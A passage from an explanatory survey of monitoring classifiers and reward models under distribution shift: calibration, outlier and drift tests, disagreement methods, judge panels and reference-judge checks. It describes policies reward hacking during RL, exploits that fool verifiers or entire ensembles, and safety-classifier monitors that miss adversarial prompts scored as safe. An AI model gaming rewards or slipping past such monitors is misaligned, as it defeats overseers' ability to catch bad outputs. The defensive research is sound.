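The pages and scores are the same in all three rows, so any method that uses only these must give the same estimate for each row, however many unlabelled pages it has. CBPE and DoC both give 90 per cent, which is correct only in the first row.

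Garg and colleagues prove that nobody can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new inputs without an assumption that fixes how the new labels depend on those inputs, even with complete knowledge of the labelled distribution and the new inputs. They also show that any method that always estimates accuracy correctly when only the mix of inputs changes must be wrong in some cases where only the base rate changes.

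*Importance weighting*, for example, gives more weight to labelled items that resemble the new inputs and measures performance on the weighted set. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that this method assumes the relation between inputs and labels hasn't changed, as in the first row. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption but recalibrates the scores for the new mix of inputs. Its method beat the alternatives across more than 900 combinations of census data and models.

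If only the base rate has changed, a different correction works. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast classifiers, describes adjusting each score's odds:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

A score of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1. The base rate fell from 50 per cent (odds of 1) to 20 per cent (odds of 0.25), so the new odds are 2.25 to 1, or a probability of 69 per cent. This is correct for the second row but not the first. The direction of causation discussed earlier can help a team choose between the two corrections, but neither works for the third row.

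### When the model stays confident

Calibrating a model on familiar data often helps much less on unfamiliar data. The usual method, *temperature scaling*, divides the model's raw scores by a constant, chosen on held-out data, before converting them to probabilities. This changes the model's confidence but not its predicted class. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration* (Tian, Shen and colleagues, 2021) tested temperature scaling on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and on corrupted copies of them.

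| | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.2% | 69.8% |
| Calibration error | 0.015 | 0.148 |
| Calibration error with temperature scaling | 0.003 | 0.107 |

Temperature scaling removed 80 per cent of the calibration error on clean images but only 28 per cent on corrupted ones.

The same problem can affect safety classifiers. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect toxic comments from a language model's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers the model uses to represent text. They then altered the embeddings to simulate a developer updating the language model but keeping the old classifier. Accuracy fell to 51.7 per cent, close to guessing on an evenly split test, while mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The classifier gave 72 per cent of its wrong answers with confidence above 0.8. DoC would have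 predicted a 12-point fall in accuracy, but the real fall was probably around 30 points.

Confidence stayed high because the classifier computes it from a comment's distance to the boundary between toxic and harmless. The noise moved many comments across the boundary, but their average distance from it did not shrink.

The experiment shows that this failure is possible, but not how often real updates cause it. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings differently. They also describe a noise level of 0.02 as about 2 per cent of an embedding's length, but their formula for random noise applies that level to each of the roughly 900 numbers in the embedding, so the total change is about 60 per cent of the length.

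Confidence is an even worse guide when a policy is training against the scoring model, because training favours outputs that score highly. In the earlier invented training run, precision fell from 98 per cent at step 10 to 46 per cent at step 38 as exploits spread. If the verifier had given accepted correct answers an average score of 0.90 and accepted exploits an average of 0.99, CBPE's estimate of precision would have risen from 90 to 95 per cent over the same steps.

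### Calibration of reward models

*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for measuring uncertainty in reward models, defines calibration in terms of the probability that one answer is preferred to another. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer that scores 2 points higher than another has an 88 per cent probability of being preferred. If the model is calibrated, judges prefer the higher-scoring answer in 88 per cent of the pairs with that gap.

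If they prefer it in only 73 per cent, the developer can shrink the score differences. *Platt scaling* fits two constants, a and b, to labelled pairs:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × difference + b))

With a = 0.5 and b = 0, a lead of 2 points would become a confidence of 73 per cent. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on people's conversations with chatbots, used this method and reached a calibration error of 2.76 per cent. It fitted the constants on half of a benchmark and tested them on the other half, so the result doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs.

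The average confidence of a calibrated reward model estimates how often it picks the better answer in a pair. It doesn't estimate precision, because the better of two answers can still be bad.

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model on pairs of summaries. They translated the prompts, the answers or both from English, the language of the model's training data, into French, Spanish and German.

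| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar answers did much more harm than unfamiliar prompts. This matters in reinforcement learning because the policy's answers change as it learns, even if the prompts stay the same.

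LeVine and colleagues also replaced, added or deleted words at random. With moderate changes to the answers, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With extreme changes, confidence fell too, and the model was better calibrated than on the original answers. Good calibration doesn't make the model reliable, because a model that gives every pair 50 per cent and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which answer is better. LeVine and colleagues also note that the original labels may no longer apply to heavily altered summaries.

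Newer reward models can be better calibrated on standard tests. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a model to predict probabilities for different levels of quality. The best version had a calibration error of 5.2 per cent on the RewardBench benchmark, compared with 26.7 per cent for the baseline.

Process reward models, which estimate the chance that an unfinished solution will reach the right answer, have also been tested on unfamiliar problems. According to *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), they consistently overestimate this chance, especially when a weaker language model writes the solution. Fine-tuning largely removed this bias, while simpler corrections did poorly on unfamiliar competition problems. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) also tested recalibration on such problems, using solutions written by six language models. Recalibration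 reduced calibration error overall, most for solutions by the weakest language models, but not where the reward model was already well calibrated.

The same score can therefore mean a different chance of success depending on which model wrote the solution. A correction that a developer fits to an early version of a policy may be wrong for a later one.

### Recalibrating on fresh labels

Checking whether scores are still calibrated takes new labels, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out in its review of monitoring for financial risk models. A team can combine confidence with labelled audits as follows:

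1. At regular intervals, label a random sample of the items the model has recently accepted.
2. Fit a correction, such as Platt scaling, that makes the scores match the new labels.
3. Use the corrected scores to estimate precision until the next labels arrive.
4. Record the size of the correction each time.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* cites a finding by Li and Yang that 50 labels from the new data can recover most of the lost calibration. Fifty labels are enough to fit one or two constants, but too few for a ten-bin reliability diagram. If precision is 90 per cent, the margin of error with 50 labels is about 8 points, so they can reliably correct only a large error.

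The size of the correction can reveal a failure that precision alone doesn't. In the invented example below, a team labels 300 accepted items each week.

| Week | Mean score | Precision in the labelled sample | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 90% | −1 point |
| 2 | 86% | 85% | −1 point |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | −6 points |
| 4 | 92% | 79% | −13 points |

In week 2, precision fell because the inputs were harder, but the scores fell with it and remained reliable. In week 3, precision hardly changed, but the model had become overconfident. With 300 labels, the margin of error is about 3 to 4 points, so a 6-point correction is unlikely to be due to chance.

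A team that wants to check after every label can adapt the betting test from the previous section. For an accepted item with score s, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 + L(s − y)

where y is 1 if the item is good and 0 if it is bad. If each item's chance of being good is at least as high as its score, the odds never favour the gambler, and the same limit on false alarms applies. With L = 1, a bad item scored 0.9 multiplies the wealth by 1.9, and a good one multiplies it by 0.9. If only 80 per cent of such items are good, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 68 labels. If only 70 per cent are good, it takes about 25.

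An average correction can miss a rare exploit with very high scores, so the team should also calculate the correction for the highest-scoring items separately. If it is large there, recalibration will give a more accurate estimate of precision but won't fix the model. Platt scaling with a positive a keeps items in the same order, so if exploits score higher than correct answers, any threshold that rejects the exploits will also reject the correct answers.

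## Tests for unfamiliar inputs and disagreement between models

Recalibration requires new labels, and a rare exploit can still score above every correct answer afterwards. Two kinds of check avoid these problems because they need no new labels and don't rely on the score. One tests whether the inputs have changed, and the other tests whether models that agree on the labelled data still agree on the new data. Both can flag good items that are unfamiliar and miss bad items that look familiar.

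### Scoring single items for novelty

A classifier produces one raw output per class and then converts these outputs to probabilities. The *energy score*, from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), uses the raw outputs directly:

energy = −T log(sum over classes of e^(output / T))

T is a constant, often 1, and higher energy suggests a less familiar input. Suppose a classifier gives one page raw outputs of 10 and 6, and another page 4 and 0. Confidence depends only on the gap between the outputs, so it is 98 per cent for both pages. The energies are −10.02 and −4.02, which marks the second page as less familiar. On common image benchmarks, energy separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than confidence did. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) turns the score into a test by setting the threshold at the 95th percentile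 of energies on familiar data, so 5 per cent of familiar items are flagged by design.

LeVine and colleagues adapted the energy score to reward models, because it needs only the model's outputs and developers don't always release the training data. They replaced the class outputs with the scores of the two answers in a pair:

energy = −log(e^r(A) + e^r(B))

This version is flawed because Bradley–Terry training fixes only the difference between two scores, while the energy also depends on their level. A pair scored 2 and 1 has an energy of −2.31. If both scores rise by 6 points, the energy falls to −8.31 but the modelled preference stays the same. Reinforcement learning pushes scores up, so a policy's exploits could appear more familiar under this test than its original answers.

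The *Mahalanobis distance* uses a model's internal representation of an item, a list of numbers s, and measures how far it lies from the representations of familiar items:

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Here μ is the mean of the familiar representations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose a representation has two uncorrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 4 and 0.5. An item 4 units from the mean on the first number has a distance of 1, which is ordinary, while an item 2 units from the mean on the second has a distance of 4, which is very unusual.

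### InfoRM's outlier measure

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use this distance to monitor a policy during training. Their reward model, InfoRM, has a narrow internal layer between the language model and the final score. The numbers in this layer make up its *latent space*. Training encourages the layer to keep information about which answer people preferred and to discard everything else about the text:

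objective = I(latent; preference) − β × I(latent; text | preference)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is meant to remove features such as length, which often accompany good answers but don't make them good.

The monitor itself is the *Mahalanobis Outlier Probability* (MOP). It takes four steps:

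1. Collect responses from the starting model, before reinforcement learning, and from the current policy. Run both sets through InfoRM to get their latent representations.
2. Calculate the mean and covariance of the starting model's representations, then the squared distance D² of each policy response from that mean.
3. Convert each squared distance to a p-value, p = 1 − F(D²), where F is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the latent space has dimensions. If the starting model's representations follow a normal distribution, p is the chance that one of its own responses would lie at least this far out.
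4. Report the share of policy responses with p below 0.01.

In two dimensions, the p-value is e^(−D²/2). In the example above, the item at distance 1 has a p-value of 0.61, and the item at distance 4 has a p-value of 0.0003, which makes it an outlier.

In theory, about 1 per cent of the starting model's own responses are outliers. But Miao and colleagues discard the starting responses furthest from the mean so that the rest look more like a normal distribution. This shrinks the familiar region and can raise the baseline outlier rate, so a team should measure that rate on fresh responses from the starting model.

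Miao and colleagues trained four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In runs that used an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. GPT-4, used as the judge, also chose these models' answers less often later in training. MOP was computed with InfoRM rather than the reward model used in training, so it is a more independent check than the training reward.

They propose using MOP for early stopping, with training halted when the share of outliers climbs. In the invented training run from earlier, exploits made up 1.5 per cent of outputs at step 10 and 6.3 per cent at step 20. If every exploit were an outlier, along with 1 per cent of the other outputs, MOP would be 2.5 per cent at step 10 and 7.2 per cent at step 20. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, the baseline of 10 outliers would vary by about 6 either way by chance, so the 25 outliers at step 10 would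 stand out while precision was still 98 per cent. If the exploits were not outliers, MOP would stay at 1 per cent throughout.

Miao and colleagues also subtract a multiple of the distance from the reward, to discourage the policy from producing outliers. A low MOP is then less informative, because the policy has learned to avoid the outliers that MOP counts. Their comparison of answers is better evidence that the penalty helps. GPT-4 judged answers to prompts that test harmlessness, and a Llama 2 policy trained with the penalty won 39 per cent of comparisons against one trained without it and lost 16 per cent.

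### Whether an outlier is bad or only new

A large distance shows that a response is unlike the starting model's responses. Miao and colleagues tested whether outliers were also bad by having GPT-4 look for known signs of reward hacking, such as excessive caution, irrelevant answers and repetition. The responses it flagged were outliers in InfoRM's latent space, while the policy's normal responses stayed close to the starting model's. This held for all four language models on 15 datasets.

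The result depends heavily on the latent space. In an ordinary reward model's latent space, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked responses, so a team can't expect the same performance from adding a Mahalanobis test to an existing reward model. The choice of distance also mattered. In one InfoRM test, straight-line and cosine distance failed to separate hacked responses from normal ones.

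GPT-4 was also searching for faults that researchers already knew about, so a new kind of exploit that resembled a preferred answer could escape both GPT-4 and the outlier test. The test might also flag good responses, such as valid proofs that a policy had learned to write but the starting model could never produce. The experiments covered chat and summarisation, where good responses stayed near the starting model's, so they don't show what happens when a policy gains a substantially new ability.

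The problem isn't limited to reward models. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that these tests measure something other than whether an input is out-of-distribution. Uncertainty-based tests flag familiar inputs that are hard to classify, such as a blurred photograph that could show a cat or a dog. Feature-based tests flag inputs whose representations are far from those of the training data, whether or not the inputs come from a new source. They can't separate fluent nonsense from a real encyclopedia article if the classifier represents both in the same way. Li and colleagues find that larger models, more data and training on example outliers don't remove the problem.

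### Comparing whole streams

A change can be too small to see in any single item but clear across hundreds. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov* (KS) test compares the scores in a recent window with a fixed set of reference scores. For every possible cut-off x, it finds the share of scores at or below x in each set, and reports the largest gap:

D = max over x of |share of recent scores ≤ x − share of reference scores ≤ x|

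If 92 per cent of reference scores are below 0.5 but only 70 per cent of recent ones are, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D is at least 0.22. For a single comparison of 100 recent scores with 500 reference scores, the usual 5 per cent threshold is about 0.15. A monitor that repeats the test needs a higher threshold because, as with repeated audits, each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm.

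*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) works on embeddings instead of scores. It measures the similarity of two items with a function such as

k(x, y) = e^(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly similarity falls. The squared discrepancy is then

MMD² = average similarity within the old items + average within the new items − 2 × average between old and new

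The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the average similarity among old items plus the average among new items, minus twice the average between old and new items. If these averages are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, the result is 0.3. If old and new items come from the same source, the three averages should be about equal and the result close to zero. To set a threshold, a team can randomly split the old items into two groups many times and record how large the result gets by chance. MMD can detect a change in the inputs that leaves the scores unchanged, which a KS test on the scores can't.

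### Changed scores and lost accuracy

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested the KS monitor on four classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content. A false positive here is a harmful prompt that a classifier passes as safe. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a different kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Leong set each threshold by running the monitor on 50 streams with no shift and taking the 97th percentile of the largest KS values.

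In 86.8 per cent of 800 runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the shift began and stayed silent on a matching stream with no shift. The other runs failed because of false alarms, either before the shift or on the matching stream. The monitor eventually raised an alarm on every shifted stream. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the shift.

No single setting suited every classifier. When the inputs switched to paraphrased harmful prompts, the alarm went off after 28 prompts for DeBERTa, a small classifier, and 86 for ShieldGemma, a much larger one. When they switched to prompts with an adversarial suffix (text that an attacker optimises to fool a classifier), it went off after 37 prompts for DeBERTa and 28 for ShieldGemma.

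The experiment measured changes in the scores, not losses of accuracy. The streams switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so even a perfect classifier would have set off the alarm by correctly giving the new prompts higher harm scores. A classifier that mistook every harmful prompt for a harmless one might not have set it off.

Leong came close to testing that second case. An attack had produced 22 harmful prompts that DeBERTa scored as safe. When these prompts made up the shifted part of the stream, the monitor on DeBERTa missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs. Most of the prompts had scores near 0.01, like the harmless prompts before them. The monitor on Llama Guard, another classifier, which the attack had not targeted, raised an alarm in 14 of the 40 runs. All the runs reused the same 22 prompts, and a length limit cut the adversarial suffix from 4 of them, so these figures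 don't give a reliable detection rate, but they do show how a monitor that uses only scores can miss false positives.

Small shifts also took longer to detect. In a simulation where harmful prompts arrived at a constant rate, the KS monitor detected the change in at least 80 per cent of runs only when those prompts made up at least 20 per cent of traffic. CUSUM reached the same detection rate when they made up 4 per cent, but took about 930 prompts.

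Ordinary variety in the traffic caused many false alarms. Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including creative writing, code and long conversations, and ran them through DeBERTa. The monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 per cent. Resetting the threshold on the mixed traffic brought the rate down to 2.6 per cent. For CUSUM, one run of this experiment produced constant false alarms and another almost no increase, and Leong could not reconcile the two.

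The number of reference scores also affects detection. In one test, the share of shifted prompts rose gradually to 30 per cent. Increasing the number of reference scores from 100 to 500 lowered the alarm threshold from 0.29 to 0.19, and the monitor detected the shift in all 10 streams instead of 4. The extra scores need no labels, but the team must be confident that they come from a period when the classifier was working.

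MMD detected the shift in all 120 streams Leong tested it on, as soon as a full window of new prompts had arrived. It responded the same way to every kind of shift, so it showed that the inputs had changed but not how much the change mattered.

### When the correction also fails

After an alarm, a team may want to keep using the classifier but withhold its less reliable verdicts. *Conformal prediction* does this by giving a set of possible labels instead of one. In its basic form it has three steps:

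1. For each labelled item, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label.
2. Find the value that 90 per cent of the labelled items fall below.
3. For a new item, include every label whose value is below that limit. If the set contains exactly one label, use it. Otherwise, send the item to a person.

On familiar data, about 90 per cent of the prediction sets contain the true label. This share is called *coverage*, and it can fall sharply when the data shifts. In Leong's tests, paraphrasing harmful prompts cut Llama Guard's coverage from 89 to about 18 per cent.

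*Weighted conformal prediction* tries to correct this by applying importance weighting to the labelled items. A team trains a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then weights each labelled item by that classifier's odds that the item is new. But embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, so with only a few hundred items the second classifier can separate old from new perfectly. It then gives every labelled item a weight near zero. Leong's method raised all such weights to a minimum of 0.1, which made them equal and so removed the correction.

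This happened to three of the four classifiers, on every shift tested, and without any error message. On paraphrased prompts, weighting raised Llama Guard's coverage by only 1.5 points. A team can detect the failure with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

With 300 labelled items, a value of 300 means that all the weights are equal. This is reassuring if nothing has changed, but after a clear shift it suggests that the correction is having no effect.

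Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers before estimating the weights raised coverage on known jailbreaks from 55.5 to 88.5 per cent for Llama Guard and from 69 to 89.5 per cent for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, the weights collapsed again for both. The test suited this method poorly because weighting assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, whereas all the labelled items were harmless and all the new ones counted as harmful.

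### Training a model to disagree

Disagreement tests come closer to showing whether a verdict can be trusted. Suppose a filter accepts a batch of new pages. If the labelled data determine how to classify such pages, other models that fit those data will accept them too. So if another model fits the data equally well but rejects the whole batch, the labelled data give little support for accepting those pages.

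Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into a method called Detectron. Saragih, Cao and Balaji (2025), in *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold*, describe how it works. In outline:

1. Take a batch of new inputs and record the model's verdicts.
2. Train a copy of the model to keep its verdicts on familiar data while contradicting them on the new batch.
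3. Measure the share of the batch on which the copy now disagrees with the original.
4. Repeat the procedure with familiar batches, and raise an alarm if disagreement on the new batch is unusually high.

Training makes the copy disagree by minimising the average of −log(probability) over every class except the original verdict. With two classes, this pushes up the probability of the opposite verdict. Detectron works with any kind of classifier and needs few new inputs, but it needs access to the training data and must train new models for each check.

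*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that avoids both drawbacks. The classifier is given a final layer that produces a range of plausible outputs for each input instead of a single set. D3M draws many alternative sets of verdicts on a batch from this range, calculates the share of the batch on which each set differs from the model's usual verdicts, and keeps the largest share. It first does this on many familiar batches and stores the results. In use, it raises an alarm if the figure for a new batch exceeds, say, 90 per cent of the stored ones.

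The table shows how often each method raised an alarm in three cases where the model's performance had fallen, using 50 new inputs and a permitted false-alarm rate of 10 per cent.

| Method | Heart-disease records from new hospitals | Newly collected photographs | Lymph-node slides from new hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Ordinary ensemble | 64% | 68% | 82% |
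| Mahalanobis distance (a variant) | 66% | 4% | 89% |
| MMD (with a learned similarity function) | 27% | 5% | 69% |

The new photographs look much like the old ones, and MMD and the Mahalanobis distance raised alarms on them no more often than they might have without a shift. The disagreement methods detected most of these failures. However, D3M's results on the heart-disease records had a standard deviation of 33 points between repeat runs, and the method needs careful tuning.

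D3M also raised few alarms when a shift barely affected the model's performance. In that test, Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days, then ran it on later records. When they instead trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, performance fell and D3M detected the change.

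D3M produces its alternative verdicts by varying only the final layer, so they all depend on the same internal features. If those features don't distinguish an exploit from a correct answer, the alternatives will accept the exploit too. Disagreement could even fall as a policy learns an exploit that the model accepts with near certainty.

### Reward-model ensembles

An *ensemble* is a group of models trained for the same task, often from different random starting points. Its members tend to agree on familiar items, so disagreement suggests that an item is unfamiliar. Coste, Anwar and colleagues applied this to reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Miao and colleagues tested three methods from this line of work for combining the members' scores: the average, the lowest, and the average with a penalty for disagreement, which can be a multiple of the variance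 between the scores.

The invented example below uses four reward models and subtracts the variance once.

| Answer | Four scores | Average | Lowest | Average − variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Exploit that fools two models | 5.0, 4.8, 0.4, 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.2 | −2.7 |
| Exploit that fools all four | 5.0, 4.8, 4.9, 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.9 |

The average ranks both exploits above the good answer. The other two rules rank the exploit that fools only two models below the good answer, but still rank the one that fools all four above it. Using disagreement within the ensemble as a monitor would flag the first exploit but miss the second, because the models agree unusually closely on it.

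*Helping or Herding?*, by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, concludes that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Later work has found alternatives that do better than an ensemble. When Miao and colleagues trained Llama 2 policies on prompts that test helpfulness, the policy trained with InfoRM alone won 44 to 49 per cent of comparisons against policies trained with the three kinds of ensemble, and lost 15 to 18 per cent. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, so its biases may affect these figures.

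### How many independent votes a panel contains

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether models from different companies still share errors, using nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

Kohli measured the correlation between each pair of judges' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same items. The average was 0.391. A standard formula converts this to an effective number of independent votes:

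effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

where k is the number of judges. For nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and about 29 of those answers were wrong. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge. Many of these items are ambiguous even to people, but the panel also gave only about as much information as two independent judges on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two chatbot answers.

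Newer models are more accurate, but their errors overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs, and each model was right on 91 to 93 per cent of them. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which made the three judges equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

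Adding five small open-weight models to a panel of six frontier models doubled the effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were often wrong, and the larger panel's majority vote was 91.5 per cent accurate, compared with 93.3 per cent for that of the three frontier models. Such a panel is more useful for flagging answers for review than for deciding whether they are correct, because a weak model may reject an answer that every strong model wrongly accepts.

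Hossain and colleagues also warn that the average correlation can mislead. When they gave a small group of judges a shared weakness, the average correlation sometimes fell even though majority votes became less reliable. They recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find which mistakes the judges share. This check can reveal only mistakes that occur in the trusted set, so the set needs to include current inputs.

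### Telling harmful shift from harmless shift

A monitor that raises an alarm at every change is little use if most changes do no harm. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tackle this with a method called CALD. They designed it for prior-fitted networks, which are models that classify the rows of a new table by looking at labelled example rows, without further training. The procedure is similar to Detectron's:

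1. Set aside a small group of familiar, labelled items, called the anchor.
2. Record the model's verdicts on a new batch.
3. Briefly train the model's final layers to predict the anchor labels correctly while contradicting the verdicts on the new batch. The quantity to minimise is the anchor loss plus a multiple of the disagreement loss.
4. Measure the anchor loss. Raise an alarm if it is lower than in 95 per cent of trials with familiar batches.

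A low anchor loss is a warning sign that the new batch is unfamiliar. The model is usually less certain of its verdicts on an unfamiliar batch, so it can change them without disturbing its verdicts on the anchor. If the batch is familiar, contradicting sound verdicts on it interferes with getting the anchor right, so the anchor loss stays high.

Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD and 15 other monitors on 14 datasets. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, which gave seven harmful shifts and seven harmless ones. Each monitor had a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent on data with no shift. The table shows their average results for some of the monitors. CALD has two rows because they ran it on two prior-fitted networks, TabICL and TabPFN.

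| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | False alarms on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD on TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD on TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| Model's confidence | 95% | 55% |
| Energy score | 88% | 70% |
| MMD (with a learned similarity function) | 94% | 83% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64% | 87% |

CALD on TabICL had the best balance of these monitors, though its lead over plain confidence was modest. On one dataset of personal incomes, the shift made the model 9.4 points more accurate, yet confidence, energy, MMD and Mahalanobis distance raised an alarm on every batch. CALD raised none. But on hospital-readmission records, where accuracy also rose slightly, CALD raised a false alarm on at least 92 per cent of batches. On bank-marketing records, it raised a false alarm on at least 98 per cent of batches, where accuracy fell by 4.4 points, slightly too little to count as harmful.

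Better tuning can't remove the cause of these false alarms. Accuracy changes only if more or fewer inputs fall where the model makes mistakes, while CALD responds to changes anywhere. Suppose a model is always right on two kinds of record and always wrong on a third, and the mix goes from 60, 30 and 10 per cent to 30, 60 and 10. Accuracy stays at 90 per cent even though the inputs are very different. Nguyen and colleagues prove that no monitor relying only on such features can match its alarms perfectly to harmful changes.

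CALD's guarantees are also narrow. With 50 familiar trials and a 5 per cent limit, the chance of a false alarm on unshifted data is at most 7 per cent, but only if the team fixes all the settings in advance. For the results above, the researchers used known shifted data to help choose a learning rate for each dataset, though a fixed rate gave similar results on average. The proof that CALD detects harmful shifts covers only extreme ones, and its main condition held on none of the ten datasets where the researchers checked it. CALD also isn't meant for adversarial inputs or for changes in what counts as a correct answer, so it isn't guaranteed to catch a policy that has learned a confident exploit.

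An alarm's usefulness depends on how common harmful shifts are. If one shift in five is harmful, the averages in the table imply that 36 per cent of alarms from CALD on TabICL would signal a real loss of accuracy, compared with 30 per cent for confidence and 22 per cent for MMD. A team would still need labels to tell which alarms were real.

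## Checking a reward model against a stronger judge during training

Tests for unfamiliar inputs can't show whether an unfamiliar output is wrong. During reinforcement learning, a team can find out by sending some of the policy's outputs to a *reference judge*, which is more trusted and more expensive than the verifier that supplies the reward. The reference judge may be a group of people, a stronger model or an exact program. The team uses it only for checks because judging every output this way would cost too much.

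### The procedure

The team repeats four steps at regular points in training, called checkpoints:

1. Take a few hundred to a thousand prompts and have the current policy answer them afresh.
2. Score every answer with the training verifier.
3. Score the same answers with the reference judge, without showing it the verifier's verdicts.
4. Record the gap between the two average scores, and the share of accepted answers that the reference judge rejects.

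If the reference judge is right, that share is 1 minus precision. The gap is simpler to plot, but it can hide errors. For accept-or-reject verdicts,

gap = (answers only the verifier accepts − answers only the reference judge accepts) / all answers

The invented example below has 1,000 answers at each of three checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Both accept | Only verifier accepts | Only reference accepts | Both reject | Gap | Accepted answers the reference rejects |
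|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 30 | 100 | 370 | −7 points | 6% |
| 2 | 540 | 70 | 70 | 320 | 0 | 11% |
| 3 | 520 | 120 | 40 | 320 | +8 points | 19% |

At the second checkpoint the two averages are equal, even though the verifier wrongly accepts more than twice as many answers as before. It also rejects 70 good answers, and the two kinds of error cancel out.

Both judges need to score the same answers. At the second checkpoint, the margin of error on the gap is about 2.3 points with 1,000 shared answers, but it would be about 4.3 if each judge had scored a separate sample of 1,000, and 4.2 with only 300 shared answers. With graded scores, a steady gap may only mean that one judge is stricter, so a change in the gap is more informative than its size.

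### A more accurate verifier that a policy exploited

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, used this procedure while training a 7-billion-parameter language model on maths problems. A program compared each answer with an answer key. Such programs reject many correct answers because of how the answers are written, so a small language model rechecked every answer the program rejected.

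The researchers tried an off-the-shelf model as the verifier, then a copy they had fine-tuned to judge answers. On a test set of answers that the program had rejected, fine-tuning raised precision from 68 to 73 per cent and the true-positive rate from 49 to 62 per cent.

At each checkpoint the policy answered 1,000 training questions, and GPT-4o acted as the reference judge. People had checked GPT-4o's verdicts on 1,000 examples, and their agreement with it, corrected for chance, was 0.93 out of 1.

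With the fine-tuned verifier, the training reward and the reference reward stayed close until about iteration 450. The training reward then jumped, and the reference reward fell steeply towards the end of training. Most of the exploits were degenerate or meaningless text. Someone who saw only the training reward could have mistaken the jump for a breakthrough. With the off-the-shelf verifier, the two rewards stayed close throughout.

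Huang and colleagues also built 13 kinds of adversarial answer from 471 problems and counted how often each verifier accepted them. The table gives the highest acceptance rate among six representative kinds.

| Second-opinion verifier | Precision | True-positive rate | Highest probe success | During training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf | 68% | 49% | 26% | rewards stayed close |
| Fine-tuned | 73% | 62% | 35% | rewards parted near iteration 450 |
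| xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without written reasoning | 90% | 78% | 1% | gap below 0.004 |

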